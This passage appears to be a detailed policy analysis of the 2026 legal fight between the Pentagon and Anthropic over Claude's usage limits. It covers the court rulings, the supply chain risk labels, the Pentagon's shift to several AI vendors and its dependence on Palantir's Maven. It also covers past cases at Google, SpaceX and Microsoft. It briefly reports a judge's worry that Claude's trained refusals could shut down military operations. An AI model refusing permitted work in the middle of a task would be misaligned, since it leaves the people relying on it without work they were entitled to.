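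Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not such an act. The Pentagon also skipped several required steps. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, produced it instead. He did so one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

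One of the government's better arguments was that declining to buy from Anthropic would not keep Claude out of other companies' products. Contractors have had trouble finding it in their own software. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this problem in his memo and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor's standard Claude subscription might qualify. The rules may therefore have left a real gap, even if the government thought of the argument late.

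Lin ruled that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked any authority to order every agency to stop using its technology. She still blocked the order because it was retaliatory and gave the company no hearing. A similar order from a future president would be harder to challenge if it came with a neutral explanation and proper notice.

The government asked Lin to delay the permanent injunction for seven days. She refused, pointing out that the government had complied with the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

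### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8, three judges hearing Anthropic's challenge to section 4713 declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case, though they agreed to hear it quickly. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department welcomed the decision and argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

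The same judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He cited Claude's trained refusals and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. According to Reuters, he called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

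The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks.

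There is a good case for that deference, because judges can't easily tell whether a model will fail in combat. If they wrongly keep it in service, soldiers may die, while a company that they wrongly exclude loses money. But the same argument could defend nearly any exclusion of a military supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May that the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude without applying a label it usually reserves for companies from adversary countries, Bloomberg Government reported. Judge Karen Henderson based her dissent on the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026) also discusses that definition in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's record points to different threats.

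Both courts could be right about the statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 covers "any person", and the majority held that a company's motives do not matter under section 4713. The courts' readings of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin treated the inquiry about the Maduro raid as one employee's question, which Amodei had settled, while Katsas treated what appears to be the same episode as a source of lasting doubt.

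The courts disagree more sharply about speech. Lin reviewed two angry public posts and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion. A court could consistently find that the posts were retaliation and the exclusion was a purchasing decision, but Lin found that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory too. That designation and the one before the D.C. Circuit both date from March 3, and the government defended both with Michael's memo. The majority's explanation also fits poorly with the government's position in California, where its lawyers described a risk that would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the term.

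### What is still in force

| Power | Legal basis | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Ordinary purchasing rules | Available; neither court restricted it |
| Order to all federal agencies | None cited | Blocked by Lin |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Blocked by Lin |
| First designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Struck down by Lin |
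| Second designation | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Compelled production | Defense Production Act | Threatened but never used |

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defense work, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation does not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude or defense contractors from using it for unrelated business.

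The fate of the original contract is less clear. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. Government lawyers later argued to Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

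As of November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that requests for rehearing can succeed, but not how often they fail.

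The government was expected to appeal Lin's August judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. It had already appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation while the D.C. ruling stood, two appeals courts would disagree about the same dispute, giving the Supreme Court a reason to hear it.

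The lawsuits have not been settled, although Anthropic's relations with the White House have improved. Amodei and senior officials discussed working together on Mythos in April, and Anthropic has since given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealings with the administration, as Curi reported. The Pentagon has been less willing to reconcile.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The estimate came from a company that needed to prove harm, but the government offered no evidence to rebut it.

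The military contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, Anthropic risked losing at least 20 times as much in 2026 as the contract could bring in annually. Two billion dollars was also about a seventh of the $14 billion in annual revenue it had in February. The Pentagon's power to punish Anthropic therefore came mostly from its influence over Anthropic's other customers.

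Before Lin's injunction, more than 100 businesses had contacted Anthropic to ask what the penalties meant for them, and investors had raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

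The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. But the second designation stayed in force throughout that period and evidently did not stop Anthropic from growing. The larger estimates assumed that Anthropic would lose all business with federal agencies and defense contractors, and the surviving penalty does not cover all of that business.

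Reuters reported that by September Anthropic was claiming the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, because lost business can include deals that never happened. Refusing may also have won Anthropic some customers. Some users boycotted OpenAI after it signed with the Pentagon, and some of those presumably moved to Claude, but Lin's judgment contains no figure for customers gained.

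### The next developer that refuses

For now, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms can expect to lose its contract and possibly all its defense work. It has a good chance of defeating a boycott like Hegseth's in court, since even the government's lawyers did not defend his authority to order one. Whether it could defeat an order covering every federal agency is harder to predict. Lin's ruling relied heavily on what Trump and Hegseth wrote and on the sequence of events. More careful officials could write the risk assessment first, avoid insults, notify the company and use only section 4713. The developer would then have much less evidence of retaliation.

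The designation can also affect business beyond its legal reach. A contractor that uses Claude for both civilian and military projects has to keep the two apart and be ready to prove it. Dropping Claude altogether may be cheaper, and lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to do so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has made contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

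Lin blocked the broadest penalties, on which most of the possible damage depended, only 27 days after Trump's post. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the other case even on a fast schedule, and by then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models. If Anthropic wins a rehearing, it will regain the right to compete for defense work, but the military will not have to return to Anthropic's models, and switching costs will now favor the company's rivals.

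Anthropic could wait for relief because the contract was a small part of its income. A hypothetical smaller company might have $50 million in annual costs and $50 million in annual revenue, with $40 million of that revenue coming from the Pentagon and its contractors. If a designation ended all that work and the company could not cut costs, it would lose about $3.3 million a month. Savings of $30 million would cover those losses for nine months, or less after legal fees. Anthropic has been waiting about nine months for relief from the second designation.

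A small company might have to concede even if it were almost certain to win, because it could run out of money before the ruling. It could ask a court to suspend the designation until then, as Anthropic did. But in its April order, the D.C. Circuit treated financial harm to one company as a fairly minor consideration in wartime, so a small company would have to persuade the judges that going out of business is different from other financial harm.

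## Buying from several vendors

While the courts considered the penalties, the Pentagon signed up other suppliers. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and a startup called Reflection AI. Oracle joined a few hours later. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies agreed to "lawful operational use", and the department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

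Emil Michael said that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and in September he called such reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon may also have wanted leverage over Anthropic. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push the company to drop its objections to "any lawful use".

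### Eight companies, fewer models

A company can sign an agreement before its models are running on the Pentagon's networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the eight companies were still finalizing details when the Pentagon made its announcement, and that the Pentagon gave no prices or dates for the models' arrival. The companies also sell different things. Michael divided them into open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

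| Company | Main contribution | Military use of its models that officials had described by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Unclassified platform; Maven |
| SpaceX | Grok | Unclassified platform; Maven |
| Google | Gemini, and a cloud | Unclassified platform |
| Nvidia | Chips, and open-weight models | None |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight models in development | None |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Clouds | None |

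GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, handles sensitive material up to Impact Level 5. It has offered three models since August 31, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The classified networks are at Level 6, for secret information, and Level 7, a semi-official term for the most sensitive systems. Michael mentioned only ChatGPT and Grok when he described Maven's new models in September. In June the Pentagon was also testing Google's models for classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The classified networks therefore went from one frontier model to at least two, but officials have not given separate counts for secret and top secret work.

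Adding a second supplier can be slow even when the military and the supplier both want it. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). On February 9, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would follow (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, it expected to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT went live nearly seven months after the announcement, following months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

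By Vincent's account, Gemini was the only model on the platform until then. By July, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, Cameron Stanley said in Edwards (2026), *Cameron Stanley*. The Pentagon had also begun moving its policy search tool, Gamechanger, onto the platform, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026). While the Pentagon was working to end its dependence on Anthropic for classified work, its staff were building a large amount of unclassified work around Google's model. That matters less in a dispute over limits, because few people want to use an unclassified office tool to direct a weapon, but it still makes switching vendors harder.

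### What it takes to swap one model for another

Software can switch models easily if all the models accept requests in the same format. Palantir's AI Platform, through which Maven uses language models, works roughly this way. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, commercial customers pick a model from a catalog, but classified networks severely limit the choice. Palantir calls its software "model-agnostic". Maven's move to other models partly supports that claim, although people familiar with Maven had expected Palantir to rebuild parts of it.

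Models that share a common format can still differ in the quality of their answers, so the Pentagon has to keep its own prompts and test questions and run them on every candidate. If three developers each release six versions a year, staff face 18 rounds of testing instead of the six they would face with one developer, and Hegseth wants each version within 30 days of its release. Warren asked the Pentagon how it compares models for a particular use and chooses between them.

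Security approval takes even longer, up to two years according to Stanley, and a model may be out of date by then. The Pentagon is trying out AI agents to do some of the paperwork. Reviewing several models at once saves time in an emergency, but the Pentagon pays for approvals it may never need.

The models also have to share a limited supply of secure computers. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said the Pentagon can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data and that secure computing is "very expensive" (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Keeping a backup model ready to run takes up chips that could otherwise run the preferred one.

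The bargaining model gives a rough idea of when a backup AI model is worth paying for. Suppose that keeping one ready costs 3 units a year and reduces the cost of a sudden switch from 30 to 5. The saving is 25, so the backup pays for itself if the chance of having to switch in a given year is above 12 percent. It may be worth buying at lower odds too, because when switching costs less, the main supplier can't insist on usage limits that are as costly to the military.

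Two suppliers provide this protection only if they can do the same work. Michael said that each model has different strengths "depending on the mission". If Maven's users send urgent requests to Grok and difficult ones to ChatGPT, each developer may become the only tested supplier for its part of the work. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos for cyber work for much the same reason, even though the Pentagon had other companies' models. A proper backup has to do some of the main model's work regularly, which means accepting slightly worse results even when the main model is available.

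Using several models also has a benefit apart from bargaining. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who worried that staff would trust a new model too much, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that users who can compare answers learn sooner that these systems don't all work the same way.

### Models the Pentagon could run itself

Open-weight models give the Pentagon the most independence from a developer, because it can run a copy on its own computers without further permission. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer can't see what happens on a classified network or withdraw the copy. The Pentagon can also train away refusals it dislikes. Michael described open source as a new effort for the department.

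The disadvantage of open-weight models is that they generally perform worse than the best closed ones. The military has already tolerated a model that wasn't the newest, since Maven's users probably had an aging version of Claude during the migration. How much the gap matters depends on the task. Analysts who summarize reports might hardly notice it, but it could be dangerous in cyber operations, where an adversary may have a better model.

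Nvidia and Reflection AI are the open-source developers in the May agreements. Nvidia publishes models, sells the chips that run them, and is an investor in Reflection. Warren pointed out in July that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model and asked why the Pentagon had chosen it. At that stage, the Pentagon could not use Reflection as an alternative supplier and was betting that it would become one.

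If a developer of open-weight models stopped publishing new ones, the Pentagon could keep its copies but would have to improve them itself or fall further behind.

### Maven and Palantir's position

Changing models leaves the military just as dependent on the platform that connects them to its data. The Maven platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, when Mazol attributed the latest growth to the war with Iran. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already risen from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The order moved Maven's contracts under an existing Army agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven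 Smart System transition* (2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system.

Maven has grown for good reasons. CSIS cites an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher and former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing because people like it. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing and clearer accountability. But each new user and data feed makes Palantir harder to replace.

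Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023) is the clearest public evidence of the government's rights. The redacted document explains why the Army bought Maven licences from Palantir without competition. Palantir had won a research contract worth up to $91.2 million in 2020 and built Maven on its own platform. The Army acknowledged that the government "does not own any rights to code developed in performance" of that contract.

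The government kept ownership of the data it put into Maven. It also got government purpose rights to any training data, AI models and code that it supplied and the contractor modified. It could therefore give these to a competitor for government work, but the competitor would have to build its own platform. The Army estimated that this would take several years and said rival systems lacked "dozens, if not hundreds" of the necessary data connections.

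Officials who want to buy without competition have a reason to exaggerate such obstacles, and later contracts may have better terms. Even so, the Army gave Palantir another sole-source order for Maven in January 2026, according to the contract database HigherGov. In March Stanley called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", and in October Toh and Mullins still described Palantir as Maven's owner.

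Maven's interfaces are more open than the platform itself. Palantir designed Maven so that other vendors could add features. In 2024 it won a $33 million contract to bring their software into a data environment that the government owns and Palantir operates (Breaking Defense, 2024). This makes it easier to replace a model or a map tool. But the Army's list of rights doesn't mention the interfaces, and permission to connect to a company's platform is less valuable than the right to rebuild it.

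Palantir may gain from competition between developers, because it can offer the military whichever model is best or cheapest while its own product stays in place. Nothing in the public record of the dispute suggests that Palantir wanted limits on use. The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir is therefore more likely to affect price and schedule than how the military can use the software, as with the weapons GAO audited.

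The Pentagon has also made long commitments to two of the infrastructure companies. It agreed to buy about $9.7 billion of Microsoft software over five years, according to the Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Its agreement with Oracle is worth nearly $7 billion over up to ten years, and the department expects to save at least $441 million by consolidating purchases, according to its *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (2026). Buying in bulk saves money partly by committing the buyer, but the Pentagon says it wants to avoid that kind of commitment with AI models.

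### How rivals can undercut a limit

A military can most easily get around a developer's limit on use when another company will supply a similar model without it. In February a senior administration official told Axios that one developer had accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level, and another source identified that developer as xAI. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that an official acknowledged the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with its rivals.

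Competition can also weaken a developer's reasons for refusing. In the earlier illustration, the developer refused because it valued the contract at 5 and the losses and harms from conceding at 15. Suppose 12 of that 15 is harm caused by the use itself. If a rival will supply the military anyway, that harm happens whatever the developer does. Refusing then avoids only 3, which is less than the contract is worth to the developer, so it signs. A developer that objects to taking part in the use, even if a rival would do so instead, would still refuse.

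In the negotiations so far, competition has not removed every limit. xAI, which reportedly wanted no limit on domestic surveillance, reached its agreement for classified systems in February, before OpenAI did. The Pentagon still gave OpenAI stronger wording on domestic surveillance in March. Two explanations fit the bargaining model: xAI's Grok may not have been a good enough substitute, or the Pentagon may have thought the wording would restrict it little, since it said it had no interest in mass surveillance.

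A developer can also keep its model out of some work by not bidding for it. This requires no promise from the military, but a competitor can still take the job. According to Axios, xAI was the only frontier developer to bid in its own right in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took part only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets.

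### Could developers hold the same limits together?

OpenAI says its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons are "generally shared by several other frontier labs". Sources told Axios that executives at OpenAI and Google had some of the same concerns as Amodei. If every developer insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching. In the model, the buyer would get V − L by staying and R − L − S by leaving. The buyer's loss from the limit, L, is the same either way, so it wouldn't affect the choice.

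The developers can hold such a limit only if the Pentagon would lose more by switching to the best supplier outside the group than by accepting it. Suppose the existing model is worth 100 to the Pentagon, every closed developer joins the group, and the best alternative is an open-weight model worth 75 with a switching cost of 20. Switching would leave the Pentagon 45 worse off, so the developers could hold a limit that reduced the existing model's value by up to 45. If xAI stayed out and offered a model worth 97 with a switching cost of 5, that maximum would fall to 8. Better open-weight models would also weaken the group, even if every closed developer joined.

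OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms it had given OpenAI, which was a modest step towards common limits. The request was also in OpenAI's interest, because a competitor with fewer restrictions would be more attractive to the military. Equal terms would have allowed Anthropic to return as a supplier, but only if it accepted OpenAI's wording, which was weaker on autonomous weapons than Anthropic wanted. Warren asked whether all eight companies had identical terms and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording that it had refused Anthropic. Outsiders can't answer either question without seeing the contracts.

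Support from rivals had limits too. OpenAI told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, yet it took on the classified work. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the letter supporting Anthropic, and Axios reported that the companies might fear revolts among their engineers. The pressure may have helped OpenAI get its March wording, but it did not stop Google from signing for classified networks in the spring. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and employees would have more influence if they were ready to leave and hard to replace.

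Antitrust law makes an explicit pact between developers risky. Competitors in the United States generally can't agree to withhold their services from a customer until it accepts their terms, even if the customer is a government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Both cases involved prices, so a court might be more lenient towards a joint limit on how a product is used. A company's lawyers would still be reluctant to test this in a dispute with the Pentagon.

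Developers have safer ways than a private pact to reach similar positions. Each can publish its own limits and decide independently to keep them, and together they can lobby Congress for a law. OpenAI also said the Pentagon planned a working group of frontier developers, cloud companies and Pentagon officials. Common terms could emerge from that group, but only if the Pentagon agreed to them.

### Rebuilding the government's own capacity

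Toh and Mullins argue that replacing one company with several wouldn't fix the deeper problem, which is that the government spent decades giving up its own ability to develop and maintain military technology. They say the government expected commercial competition to be faster and cheaper, but the defense industry consolidated into a few dominant firms. They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, above all the data systems that models learn from and use to produce intelligence. They don't propose that it stop buying commercial technology.

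Starting with data is sensible, because the government already owns much of it and can use it with any model. But the Army's 2023 document shows that although the government kept its data, it had no rights to the code Palantir wrote to combine and display it. If the military had its own data layer, it could change integrators as well as models. It would have to compete with technology companies for the engineers to build the layer and maintain it for years. Toh and Mullins accept that the government will have to absorb inefficiencies and upfront costs, but they don't estimate them.

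The Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" proposal, which was before Congress in September, seeks money for data centers that the government would own and contractors would operate. With an open-weight model, the military could use these data centers to run AI without a developer's permission or a commercial cloud. It would still depend on chipmakers and the contractors operating the data centers. Training a frontier model from scratch would be far more expensive, and the government would have to keep doing it to keep up with companies that release new versions every few months.

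Government ownership would also remove the developer from any decision about limits. Michael would presumably count that as an advantage, since he objects to a private company setting rules for the armed forces. Toh and Mullins want more public capacity to restore democratic control and keep humans accountable for the use of force. Ownership would enable officials to do this but not require them to, so any binding limit would have to come from Congress or the courts.

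## Earlier cases of suppliers restricting military use

Before Anthropic's dispute became public, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft had each restricted or withdrawn a product that a military was using. Their customers had very different alternatives, so the three cases roughly test the bargaining model's prediction that a supplier can keep a restriction in place only while the customer would lose more by leaving than by accepting it.

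### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven analyze drone footage with AI. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government. The press revealed the contract in March 2018. According to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, and nearly a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract.

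Google still planned to work on Maven until its contract ended in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find another supplier, and it did not rule out other military AI contracts, The Intercept (2018) reported. Palantir "quickly took over" the work, according to Toh and Mullins, who link to a Business Insider report from December 2019, so the handover took no more than about nine months after Google's contract ended. Microsoft, Amazon and the computer vision company Clarifai also worked on Maven, which went on to produce the targeting platform that later ran Claude.

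The protest stopped Google's involvement, which mattered to employees who did not want to take part, but Maven continued without Google.

After the protest, Google published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. By May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In Schelling's terms, Google had staked its reputation on a principle, but it could withdraw the pledge whenever the damage to its reputation seemed bearable.

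Nolan reports that Google's classified agreement names two uses for which the technology is not meant and "should not be used": mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that humans do not properly oversee. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. If so, Google's terms are weaker than the ones OpenAI published, which suggests that OpenAI's March concession did not become a standard for its rivals.

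Google's employees objected again in 2026, with less effect. Close to 600 signed an open letter, later rising to around a thousand, and management replied that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had made organizing harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Any of these differences could explain why the second protest failed.

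### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became essential to Ukraine's military soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Drone crews used it to send back video, and long-range artillery units relied on it to aim. Users connect to the satellites through small antennas called terminals. SpaceX supplied the first ones, and Poland, the United States and others later sent more.

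In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to provide coverage around Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused because he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned off existing coverage there. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed.

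SpaceX did turn off existing coverage later that month, according to Reuters (2025). Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told an engineer to cut service in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed because of the outage, though Ukraine later recaptured the town.

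SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." People near the front described the outage to Reuters, which is good evidence that it happened, though one remembered several hours without service and another several days. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from the three unnamed people.

SpaceX openly acknowledged a further restriction in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. She said the service was never meant to be a weapon (Roulette, 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). However, the US Army had recently used Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets faster (Defense One, 2023, *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for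 Ukrainian Military*). SpaceX's objection therefore seems to have depended more on who was using the service, or on the risk of escalation, than on a general principle about weapons.

Ukraine had no good substitute for Starlink. A cyberattack, which Western officials blamed on Russia, had disrupted another satellite operator early in the war. Older communications satellites have slower connections because they orbit much farther from Earth, and they are more exposed to jamming because there are few of them. Faster service from low orbit requires a very large number of satellites, since each covers a small area. Even in mid-2025, SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its closest competitor, OneWeb, had about 650. Ukraine could not have built a comparable network during a war.

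In the bargaining model, the rival's value, R, was close to zero, so Ukraine had to accept almost any limit. Its government behaved accordingly in November 2022, when the minister responsible publicly expressed trust in Starlink a few weeks after the outage.

### What the Pentagon's contract changed

Musk was not working under a military contract when he refused the Crimea request. A year later, the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, argued that future contracts should state that the military may use what it buys in war, Fortune (2023) reported. By then the Pentagon had begun paying for Starlink in Ukraine. It confirmed the contract in June 2023 but withheld the cost and length, citing operational security, according to Defense News (2023).

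The contract probably moved some control from SpaceX to the Pentagon. Isaacson said Musk had handed over control of some of Ukraine's terminals to distance himself from responsibility for the war (Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon*). In December 2024 the Pentagon paid to connect 2,500 more terminals to Starshield, a more secure military version of the service, bringing the total to 3,000 (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024)). Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, so Starshield covered at most 6 percent of them. SpaceX also still runs the satellites, and in March 2025 Musk wrote of Ukraine's army, "Their entire front line would collapse if I turned it [Starlink] off."

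The restriction on drones seems to have weakened. Some Ukrainian bomber and sea drones now carry Starlink antennas, and US attack drones used the network in the 2026 war with Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Pocketed More from America's War*. SpaceX executives then complained to defense officials that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal while using a class of service that cost roughly $25,000. If this secondhand report is right, SpaceX used the Pentagon's dependence to ask for more money during a war, much as the press owner in Klein and colleagues' example could do to a newspaper.

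### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an elite Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company opened a review.

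Microsoft had also promised customers that it would not look at their content in an investigation like this, so it searched its own financial records, internal documents and messages instead. Its president, Brad Smith, explained this to employees that September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The records showed how much Azure storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that the ministry was using AI services. Smith said this supported "elements" of the Guardian's report.

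Storage records can show that a customer keeps a great deal of data, but not that the data consists of intercepted calls. Microsoft relied on the Guardian for that, and Smith thanked the newspaper for information the company could not have obtained itself. The law firm Covington & Burling later completed an outside investigation whose findings matched the interim report, but nobody examined the contents of the military's files, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*. Microsoft therefore enforced its limit without direct proof of a breach, and might not have acted at all if the Guardian's sources had not come forward.

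On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services, and the company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. CBS News reported that intelligence sources had told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, but that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military had answered the newspaper's questions. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

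The cut may have caused more trouble than those officials admitted. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* relays a report from October 2026 that the cut was complicating an American prosecution in which six recordings are evidence. Both accounts may be true, because a backup could preserve a recording but not everything a court needs to authenticate it. Neither account is evidence that the unit stopped its surveillance.

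Israel had already tried to prevent this kind of cutoff by other suppliers. Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion Israeli government cloud contract in 2021. Leaked finance ministry documents indicate that the two companies agreed to disregard their own terms of service, according to *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, republished by Pearls and Irritations. If Unit 8200's data moved to Amazon under that contract, Amazon would have less freedom than Microsoft to object. An "any lawful use" clause gives the Pentagon similar protection.

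Microsoft's own practices changed more clearly. In June 2026 it announced tougher checks before signing contracts with national security customers, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel’s use* (2026). The head of its Israeli subsidiary and other senior staff left. Employees had protested for months, and The New Arab reported that a dozen had been fired or arrested. But IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes the company's decision to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than to criticism from staff.

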